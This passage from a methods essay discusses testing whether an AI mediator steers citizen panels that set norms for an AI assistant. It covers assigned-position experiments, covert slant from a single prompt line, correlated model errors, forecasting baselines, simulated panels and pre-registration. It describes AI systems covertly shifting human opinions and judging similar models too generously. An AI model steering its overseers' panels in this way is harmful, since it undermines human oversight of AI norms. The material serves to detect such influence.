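Of the 120 panels, 51 (42.5%) contradicted their mediator. Eighteen rejected the norm when the mediator favoured it, and 33 endorsed it when the mediator opposed it. If the estimate is right and no panel ever reacts against its mediator, 55% of panels would endorse the norm whatever the mediator's position, 30% would reject it regardless, and 15% would adopt the mediator's position. A company that holds one panel and acts on its conclusion would then run roughly a one-in-seven risk that the mediator's position determined that conclusion. An organiser who saw only the 42.5% figure would probably miss this risk and call the panels independent.

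The interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with nearly a third of panels following the mediator.

An experiment of this size is practical only with small groups, because 120 panels need 600 participants at five people per panel but 7,200 at sixty. A small group can also discuss several questions in one session. The organisers should then choose the mediator's side at random for each question separately, because participants would soon notice a mediator that favoured every proposal.

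### Setting the position and checking it

The organisers can set the mediator's position through its instructions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) made liberal, conservative and neutral versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, by adding a hidden prefix to whatever participants typed. They then gave each version the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on economic and social views. The liberal and conservative versions scored on the intended sides, and the neutral one declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions.

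A mediator spends much of its time rewording what other people have said, so testing its opinions isn't enough. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had language models improve people's social media posts on contested topics while keeping the meaning. They measured how far the edits pushed each post for or against the topic. The push correlated only moderately with the opinion the same model gave when asked directly (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to push posts against it. Adding an ideological viewpoint to the instructions shifted the edits in predictable directions, so a prompt can also set this kind of slant.

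Organisers should therefore test the mediator on the task it will perform, which is summarising discussions. They can give both versions the same recorded discussion, collect fifty summaries from each, and ask readers to judge which side each summary favours without knowing which version wrote it. If the readers do no better than guessing, the mediator's position probably hasn't affected its summaries, and a finding that the position had no influence on the outcome would mean very little.

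How openly the mediator should take sides depends on what the organisers want to learn. Li and colleagues gave their pre-discussion chatbot strict rules against arguing for or against the policy, praising or criticising the user's stance, or implying that one position was more reasonable. Organisers could give the mediator these rules in both arms, along with its assigned opinion, and see whether the opinion still influences the panels. This setup is close to how a company would run a real mediator. A second pair of arms, in which the mediator argues openly, would show how far it could lead panels if the rules failed.

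The two versions also need to match in message length and in the number of facts they offer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Strategies that produced more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. At that rate, the extra claims would be associated with 4 or 5 points of additional persuasion. So if the mediator offers many more facts for one side than for the other, the difference between the arms partly reflects the number of facts. Organisers can cap the number and length of messages and give each version the same number of checked facts, though this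 makes the test somewhat less realistic where the evidence is lopsided.

### Moderators with assigned views in live groups

The closest experiment used human moderators. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, let 107 students on a Yale politics course decide their own coursework. The students discussed the writing requirement and then the exam in 24 small groups, and voted by secret ballot after each discussion. The outcome bound the whole class. Each moderator read out three scripted statements, at the beginning, middle and end. The script was randomly assigned to support one option, the other, or neither.

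With neutral moderators, 83% of students voted for three short papers over one short paper and one long one. Support was 14 points higher when the moderator argued for the short papers and 20.5 points lower when the moderator argued against them. The moderator's position therefore moved the vote by 34.5 points, though more than 60% of the students whose moderator opposed the short papers still voted for them. The gap was about 26 points in the exam discussion, where 94% of students with neutral moderators favoured the same option, so a moderator who argued for it could raise support by at most 6 points. Organisers who want to measure influence should choose questions on which human-only panels divide fairly evenly.

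The effects are large for an intervention of only three short statements, but the estimates are less precise than they look because Spada and Vreeland treated the votes of students in the same group as independent. The scripts also combined an endorsement with an argument, so the experiment can't separate deference from persuasion.

No published experiment appears to have given an AI facilitator opposite positions in otherwise identical live groups. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) placed a bot, sometimes labeled a moderator, in small groups discussing AI in healthcare, but the bot contributed whichever arguments the group had missed. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 24 Korean groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI system argued against the emerging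 majority. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. This suggests that groups can resist an AI, but with so few groups, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. In both experiments, the group's own discussion determined what the AI argued, so neither can show whether conclusions follow a position chosen in advance. The facilitators that shifted charity allocations in the experiment by Parisi and colleagues had no assigned position.

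### Biased chatbots with one person at a time

Experiments on individuals are much more common. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 299 Americans divided a city's spare funds among four services, discussed the split with one version of the chatbot, and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version gave veterans 5.5 percentage points more and education 5.7 points less. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned American voters a chatbot that promoted one presidential candidate or the other. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale.

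*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that, among 2,004 people, views on public issues moved towards the slant of the AI summary above their search results, even though they could not ask it questions. This is relevant because much of a mediator's work is summarising.

A person alone with a chatbot has nobody to point out what it left out, whereas in a panel, one sceptical member could cancel the mediator's influence, or one persuaded member could spread it. Some experiments that look like group discussions don't test how human members influence each other. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, each of 127 participants was the only human in a chat with three AI agents.

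Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, followed the chatbot session with a conversation between people. Participants were most likely to change their minds if the chatbot had opposed them. But that chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, so it would push members of a divided panel in opposite directions. The experiment therefore can't show whether a group would end up at one position chosen for it.

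These studies also give a reason to compare two opposed mediators directly instead of comparing each with a neutral one. Fisher and colleagues found that their neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support.

### A deliberately wrong position

A panel that follows its mediator on an evenly balanced question still reaches a defensible conclusion. Organisers can set a harder test by giving the mediator a position that human-only panels firmly reject, such as that the assistant should secretly pass users' medical questions to their employers. If ten human-only panels all reject this position and several mediated panels accept it, the procedure has failed, and the organisers shouldn't rely on its other conclusions. They need to decide beforehand how many acceptances count as failure.

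Passing is weaker evidence than failing. Even if all ten mediated panels reject the position, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all ten would reject it (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The organisers should also test a subtler position that sounds kind but that human-only panels reject once somebody points out who would be harmed.

The mediator has to argue the wrong position well. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied 165 people. Those outside the control group answered moral dilemmas after hearing answers chosen to contradict the usual ones. Some heard them from six actors on a video call, and others from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. When the voice added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, it swayed people about as much as the six actors did. Without the reasoning,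 the voice had less effect, and in interviews some of the people who heard it attributed the disagreement to an undertrained machine. A mediator that asserts something absurd without reasons would therefore be too easy to resist. It might also lose credibility on later questions, so it is safer to run this test in separate panels.

The experiment also shows why panels should vote privately. Among people who faced the six actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what they wrote on their own forms, compared with 2.6% among people who heard the AI's reasoning. The size of the AI's effect is somewhat uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which side the scripted answers took.

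### A slant from one line of a prompt

A mediator can also have a slant that isn't in its instructions. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts. In an audit from May 2026, Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. They collected five explanations of each post, each containing three claims, and had GPT-5.4 classify all 1,170 claims.

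Of Grok's claims about posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of its claims about posts against abortion rights, a majority supported the post and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. One asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid of disapproval). Including it widened the gap by 20 points, and without it no statistically significant slant remained. An organiser searching the instructions for opinions about abortion would not have flagged that line. Removing a mediator's instructions one at a time would reveal such an effect, and organisers could do this with few resources before any panel meets.

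The audit covers one topic and relies on another AI model to classify the claims. It shows what Grok wrote, but not whether reading it changed anyone's mind.

### Hiring another company's model

Organisers who distrust the governed model might use a mediator model from a different company, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. After the analysis accounted for accuracy, pairs from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

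Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used a measure that resembles Cohen's kappa but corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models. Models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Models grading answers also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A mediator from another company could likewise be too generous to the governed model's replies.

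Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. If six votes all correlate at 0.42, they are worth only

6 / (1 + 5 × 0.42) ≈ 1.9

independent votes, close to the paper's own estimate of 1.88. Adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raised the estimate to 3.83 on the same benchmark. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about as little independence in a larger set of AI judges. Landemore's proposal to have several models in dialogue may therefore add fewer points of view than the number of models suggests.

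Most of this evidence concerns questions with agreed answers, and the evidence on moral questions is thinner. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports an average kappa of about 0.84 between Claude and GPT-5.5 on 100 scenarios, but agreement differed sharply between easy and hard cases. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the value choices of ten American and Chinese models correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair. The average choices of 47 people also correlated at 0.99 with the models', so this measure barely distinguishes the models from one another or from people. The spread is more informative, because individual people varied widely while the models fell into two tight clusters.

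Organisers can put their 40 questions to each candidate mediator and compare its answers with the governed model's. If another company's model gives the same answer on 36 of them, using it as the mediator instead of the governed model changes the mediator's position on only four. A mediator that disagrees more often still needs the changed-position test, because it could lead the panel away from the governed model, and the resulting contradictions would look like independent judgement.

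### Deception, artificial positions and slow effects

The experiment can be criticized for deceiving people. Spada and Vreeland's students didn't know they were in a study, but the university's ethics committee had approved it, none of the arguments was misleading, and the balanced design left the class's decision unchanged. Fisher and colleagues told participants that they would talk to an AI but not that it might be biased. They explained this afterwards and let everyone withdraw, but nobody did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a more thorough debriefing, with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

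However, explaining the bias may not undo its effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with help from an AI whose suggestions favoured one side. The attitudes of those who had this help moved towards that side. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

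It would be better to tell all participants in advance that the mediator may have an assigned position, without revealing which, and to ask for their consent. The mediator should use only true claims, and the company shouldn't act on these panels' conclusions. Disclosure could make participants more guarded than members of a real panel, but the warnings in the writing experiments failed, which suggests that disclosure wouldn't ruin the test.

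Critics could also object that an assigned position is artificial. A mediator told to favour a norm may push harder than one whose slant comes from training. If so, the experiment measures how easily a mediator could lead panels but overstates how far an ordinary one does. A subtle slant may sometimes have the stronger effect, though, since open advocacy can make people more wary. This uncertainty is a good reason to run the version with neutrality rules as well, and to use the governed model's own prior position as one of the two assigned positions.

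The hardest objection to answer is that some effects may appear only over months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, but they didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds. In groups where a third of the members were AI agents, the agents contributed 61% of the words in the final shared descriptions. This shows people gradually adopting an AI's terms, although describing a shape involves no moral judgement.

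Tsirtsis and colleagues also show mathematically how a small slant could grow. In their model, people repeatedly average their original opinion, with weight λ, and their neighbours' opinions as edited by an AI. Each edit keeps a share m of the opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the eventual shift in average opinion is the slant of a single round of edits multiplied by

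(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9, so a slant of 2 points becomes almost 4. In this version of the model, an AI edits every message, which is truer of a heavily mediated panel than of most social networks.

A weekend experiment that finds no influence can't rule out influence that builds up over months. To look for that, organisers would have to keep the mediator's assigned position the same for months in a standing panel and poll the members privately at every meeting. This would expose people to the position for much longer and make consent a more serious problem.

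## Comparing the outcome with what a model predicted

An experiment that changes the mediator's position needs many panels. Organisers who can run only one can still learn something by asking the model, before the panel meets, to predict what the panel will conclude, and storing the prediction where the mediator can't read it. This is in addition to the model's own answer about what the assistant should do, which they already record.

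A model's position can differ from its prediction, just as a defence lawyer can believe her client is innocent and still expect a conviction. The assistant in the running example plays a user's dead father whenever she asks, but it might well predict that sixty members of the public would forbid this. Comparing the panel's conclusion with the model's position shows whether people disagreed with the model, and comparing it with the prediction shows whether they told the company anything it couldn't have learned by asking the model.

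The organisers should start a new conversation, describe the panel, its briefing and its procedure in full, and ask the model for its forecast as a probability. If they ask only "what would people think?", the model may repeat its own opinion.

### Four combinations

The panel agreed with the model on 34 of the 40 questions and contradicted it on 6. Suppose the model's forecast was right on 33.

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong | Total |
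|---|---|---|---|
| Panel agrees with the model's position | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Panel contradicts the model's position | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 7 | 40 |

Each question has only two answers, so if the panel agreed with the model and the forecast was wrong, the model had predicted a contradiction. It therefore predicted seven contradictions, and three of them happened.

The 30 expected agreements reveal the least, because a captured panel and a sensible panel answering easy questions would both produce them.

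The four unexpected agreements are the best place to look for the mediator's influence, because the model predicted that people would reject its position and they accepted it. Suppose one of them concerns the role-play of the dead father. The mediator may have persuaded the participants, or a participant may have described how such a conversation helped her grieve. The transcript may show which. If human-only panels also allow the role-play, the model's prediction about the public was probably just wrong.

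Suppose one of the three contradictions that the model predicted correctly concerns the business plan. The assistant warns the user, and the panel says it should stick to the spelling, as the model forecast. This result still counts even if the company expected it, because the assistant behaves in a way that the panel rejects. The forecast could not have replaced the panel, because a company that acted on all seven predicted contradictions would have changed four behaviours that the panel accepted. A correctly predicted contradiction also suggests where the fault lies. The model apparently had information about what people want, so the company should look for a rule or a training choice that overrode it.

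The company learns most from the three unpredicted contradictions, since neither the model's position nor its forecast indicated them. The panel may have found an argument that the model gave too little weight. The panel may also have been unusual, and the organisers would need to put those three questions to another panel to check this.

### Predictable panels and captured panels

A model that knows a lot about people can predict a panel's decision without having any power over it, so the 33 correct forecasts are not a sign of capture. Almost anyone could predict, for example, that a panel will reject an assistant that secretly passes users' medical questions to their employers. The reasons against it are strong and most people share them, so the panel would reach the same conclusion whatever the mediator favoured.

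Failed forecasts don't show that the panel is independent either. Suppose the model predicts that people will reject its position on 15 of the 40 questions, but the panel copies the mediator on all 40. The forecast is then wrong on 15 questions because the mediator determined the panel's answers. Forecasts would also often fail for a panel that decided by tossing coins, even though it exercised no judgement.

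Comparing the accuracy of the model's forecasts for human-only and mediated panels is more revealing. If the forecasts are much more accurate for the mediated panels, the mediator may be steering people towards conclusions that the model can predict. The mediator could also be innocently helping groups settle on the obvious answer, for example, so this pattern is a reason to run the changed-position test but can't replace it.

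### Scoring the forecasts

The model's forecast contained information about where the panel would disagree with it. The panel contradicted the model on 3 of the 7 questions where it predicted a contradiction, and on only 3 of the other 33. Someone who picked seven questions at random would do that well about 5% of the time. The number of correct forecasts is a cruder measure, and by that measure the model did slightly worse than a forecaster who always predicted agreement, with 33 correct instead of 34.

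Probabilities capture this better. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to a yes, and o is 1 if the panel said yes and 0 if it said no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the model was 90% confident wherever it predicted agreement and 60% confident wherever it predicted a contradiction. Its score is then

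(30 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 40 ≈ 0.116.

A forecaster who always gave agreement an 85% chance would score 0.128, which is slightly worse, even though they would have to know the overall agreement rate in advance.

The organisers can measure what the panel added with the logarithmic score. If the model's forecast gave probability q to the answer that the panel reached, that answer supplied −log₂(q) bits of information. An answer given a probability of 50% supplies 1 bit, one given 90% supplies 0.15, and one given 10% supplies 3.3. The total across the 40 questions is about 22 bits, compared with 40 for a forecaster who gave every answer 50%. The three unpredicted contradictions account for 10 of the 22 bits.

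However, the score measures surprise, and a surprising answer may be foolish. Forty coin tosses would supply 40 bits to a forecaster who knew they were coin tosses. Bad forecasting also raises the panel's score. If the model had been 99% confident wherever it predicted agreement, the same 40 answers would have supplied about 28 bits. The organisers should therefore use the best forecasts they can get, from more than one source.

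### Human forecasters as a second baseline

If only the governed model made predictions, its forecasts would be the only standard for checking it, so it makes sense to ask people too. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) makes a general case for collecting predictions before results. People often call a finding unsurprising, but nobody can test this unless someone recorded their expectations beforehand. Recorded predictions also let researchers compare a result with what experts expected instead of with no effect, which can make a null result interesting.

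The interpretation of a divergence rate also depends on what people expected. A panel that contradicts the model on 6 of 40 questions looks compliant if experienced facilitators expected 15 contradictions, and combative if they expected 2. Facilitators' predictions are a much weaker reference point than a human-only panel, but collecting them takes almost no work.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 human forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite predictive, although forecasters tended to overestimate effects. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. In an earlier experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, the average forecast of 208 academic experts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Organisers should therefore average the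 forecasts and give no extra weight to confident forecasters.

Predicting a panel's outcome doesn't require many forecasters. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected 772 predictions from 106 people and suggest that 15 to 30 people would be enough for similar projects. That many forecasters give a stable average, but it may still be wrong, and the three experiments had not yet produced results to check it against. The slider's range was the one part of the format that affected predictions. People whose slider ran up to 1 standard deviation predicted an average effect of 0.21, while people whose slider stopped at 0.5 predicted 0.12. Forecasters of a panel should therefore all use the same scale.

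The comparison should include a trivial rule as well as human forecasters. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared researchers' forecasts with rules as simple as "none of these text messages will raise vaccination rates". For a panel, the rule could be that it will side with the majority in an ordinary opinion poll. If neither the model nor the human forecasters beat that rule, their failure to foresee a contradiction is weak evidence about how original the panel was.

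The forecasters shouldn't know the model's positions or consult a chatbot. Otherwise the human baseline may turn out to be the model's forecast again.

### Simulated panels

Organisers could also use a model to simulate the whole panel. They would give each of sixty AI agents a persona, such as a retired nurse from Leeds, let the agents discuss the questions, and count their votes. If the result resembled a real panel's, it could serve as a forecast and might replace expensive human-only panels.

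An early experiment gave a specific reason for doubt. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had agents with Republican and Democrat personas debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent was told only that it was American, and the researchers took its ratings as the model's own view. The third agent held its position, and the partisans drifted towards that position whether or not that agent was present. Pairs of Republican agents grew more moderate as they talked, whereas studies find that like-minded people tend to become more extreme.

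The researchers then changed the model's view by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 answers it had written in a Republican persona. When they reran the debates with the original personas, the agents moved in the Republican direction. Similar training on Democrat answers moved them the other way. The personas hadn't changed, so the shift came from the model's own slant. The models are now very old, but the design is still good.

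#### The Shin-Kori reactors

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them recent, against a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers took the records of 498 respondents to the poll's first survey, chosen to match the panel's opinions, sexes and ages. They gave each AI agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six.

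As a control, the same agents went through the three rounds alone, seeing only their own earlier statements. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction, among those who took a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After three rounds alone | After discussion, fictional plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
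| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 43.2 |

The real panel's views hardly changed during its discussions, and it ended with 59.2% for resuming. All six simulations that used the real plant's name ended with a majority for halting, so a forecast based on any of them would have been wrong.

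The agents' discussions also seem to have had little effect on their views, and a real panel whose members influenced each other so little would hardly count as deliberating. Agents who never saw one another's statements finished within 9 points of those who debated, and almost as many changed their minds. For GPT-6-sol, 14% of the debating agents and 12% of the solitary ones ended on a different side from the one they took after reading the summaries. In another test, Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their position and varied only its supposed source. 93% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own from their last turn, compared with 18% when it was attributed to another participant.

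All six models gave the real outcome when the researchers asked about it directly. Because this could have distorted the simulation, the researchers reran it with a fictional plant called Garam, removing the date and the local place names. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away. Only GPT-4.1-mini ended the rerun with a majority for resuming, at 51%. Having the outcome in their training data therefore doesn't explain the models' mismatch with the panel, and it may even have brought some of them closer to the panel in the original run. But changing the names also removed real information about the area, so it's unclear why three models moved further away.

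The comparison is somewhat unfair because the real session lasted three days and had expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. The researchers wrote those summaries, and reading them moved five of the six models towards halting, so their wording may have caused part of the error. The wording can't explain the results in the first column, where the agents' support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% before they read anything.

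Jang and colleagues found similar problems with national surveys. On eight policy questions, the models' personas differed from the Korean public by an average of 23 to 31 points. The personas were also too alike. Under the original questionnaire for three of the environmental questions, two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, likewise found that detailed personas did not clearly improve the overall match with American survey answers and often made it worse. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), adding noise to make personas less uniform makes their answers so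 unstable that a simulated panel surveyed twice shows about double the real change of opinion.

#### America in One Room

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) studied how opinions change after people read balanced information. Their human data come from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. They built a persona from 13 facts about each voter and had language models answer poll questions as these personas, before and after being given the briefing. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as all 526 personas, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as all 526, and the other three models answered 20 questions as only 100.

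The clearest failures involved five statements about supporters of the opposing party, such as the claim that they "are not thinking clearly". After deliberation, the average human rating fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10, which Wali and Tayyab interpret as a decline in hostility.

| Model | Personas | Average change | Wali and Tayyab's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | Reversal |
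| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from the humans on four of these five statements, but on only 12 of 47 policy questions. Its Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile.

Wali and Tayyab put the overshoot at five to seven times the human change, but that figure is probably too high. One of the five statements is friendly, crediting the other side with good reasons. The humans agreed with it more after deliberating, by 1.01 points, but the published average counts this as an increase in hostility. With that statement's scores reversed, the human change becomes −0.62 and Gemini's −1.31, about twice as large instead of six times. GPT-5.1's change is still in the opposite direction,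 at +0.53.

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became 0.75 points less hostile. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, which seems right. But the result also means that more than half of Gemini's original shift could have come from reading any text before answering.

The study has other limits. The models received only the briefing, while the real voters also met in moderated groups and questioned experts. In an exploratory run with simulated discussion, GPT-5.1 reversed on one of the five statements, down from four, but Gemini overshot by more. The study ran all the models between December 2025 and January 2026 and restricted them to single-number answers. Newer models may do better.

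### What the errors do to the comparison

If simulated panels err towards the model's own view, as Taubenfeld and colleagues found, using them in place of human-only panels would hide the influence the organisers are looking for. For example, if human-only panels would agree with the model on 60% of the questions but simulated panels agree on 80%, the organisers would underestimate excess agreement by 20 points and might conclude that the mediator is harmless.

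The newer evidence for such a lean is mixed. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol their eight policy questions without any persona. Given two climate strategies, it almost always chose expanding renewable energy, but 97% of its personas chose preparing for floods and heat waves. Wali and Tayyab think that a persona's answers follow the model's stereotype of the group it represents, such as Republicans. Such errors could make excess agreement look too large or too small, and the organisers couldn't know which without holding the human-only panels they had hoped to avoid. For now, a simulated panel is a poor replacement for a human-only one. It may be more useful for listing arguments that the briefing should cover, which Jang and colleagues consider promising but did not validate.

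*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against assuming that a simulation estimates effects accurately because its answers are realistic. It also reports that simulated people's attitudes matched their behaviour more closely than real people's do.

### Asking for the result directly

Simulation works for some purposes. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, though they overestimated the size of the effects. Participants in those experiments typically read something and answered questions. Predicting a panel is harder because its members also influence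 one another, and the agents in the Shin-Kori study reproduced that influence badly.

The alternative is to ask the model for the overall result directly, without simulating individual participants. For opinion polls, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model for the whole distribution of answers worked better than asking it to answer as one individual at a time.

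*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested direct forecasts on a larger scale. Six models read the plans of studies whose results appeared after the models' knowledge cut-offs, and forecast the effects without internet access. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Each model also gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so between 75% and 83% of the time. The Brier and logarithmic scores can be informative about the panel only if the model's forecasts are calibrated in this way. Forecasts also tended to be better for studies with longer plans, which is a reason to show the model the full briefing and agenda.

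Vivalt's questions were about the effects of economic programmes, and a model may be worse at predicting what sixty people will decide about an assistant that imitates the dead. Organisers can check this by having the model forecast deliberative polls whose results came out after its training ended, then comparing its score with the scores of human forecasters and a simple rule. The model's prediction is a demanding baseline for the panel only if the model does well on this test.

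## Registering the test in advance and choosing its size

The organisers store the model's forecasts before the panel meets so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. They need to record every other choice in the test in advance for the same reason. In the running example, the panel gave the opposite answer to the model on 6 of 40 questions and attached conditions to 5 more. An organiser who wants the panel to look independent can count both kinds and drop five questions where the panel and model agreed, calling them too easy, which gives 11/35, or 31%. One who wants the panel to look deferential can count only the opposite answers and drop two of those as ambiguous, which gives 4/38, or 11%. Each of these choices is easy to defend, and a reader who saw only the final percentage could not detect them.

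To pre-register the test, the organisers write down their questions, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and deposit the plan where they can't later change it to suit the results.

### What organisers could otherwise adjust

The prior position is probably the easiest thing to adjust. A model's opinions, its behaviour and its developer's rules can all differ, so an organiser who chooses between them after the panel has reported can often find a record that agrees with the panel, or one that doesn't. The organiser can also easily record the positions again with a different prompt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can affect a result. It tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings.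 Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse.

Horton and others have argued that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a convenient result. In a panel study, the human panels are expensive to repeat but the model's answers aren't. The rules for recording the model therefore need to be the strictest part of the plan.

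An organiser can also change a norm's meaning by rewording it for scoring. Suppose the panel writes that the assistant should "take care" when it plays a dead relative. The norm contradicts a model that gives no warning if the organiser rewords it as "must give a warning first", but agrees with that model if the organiser rewords it as "may do this sensitively".

Organisers can also choose when to stop. Suppose the mediator has no influence, and a critic tests for influence after every 24 panels, up to a total of 120. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one in the five tests is about 14%. A company that wants to find no influence can stop early, because a small experiment rarely detects influence, even if it exists.

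### What registration changes in practice

Most of the evidence comes from fields where researchers are tempted to report results that support their hypotheses. The largest difference is for registered reports, which, as *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect data. The journal then publishes whatever they find, if they follow the plan it reviewed. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the gap, but psychology studies are often too small for 96% to be a believable success rate.

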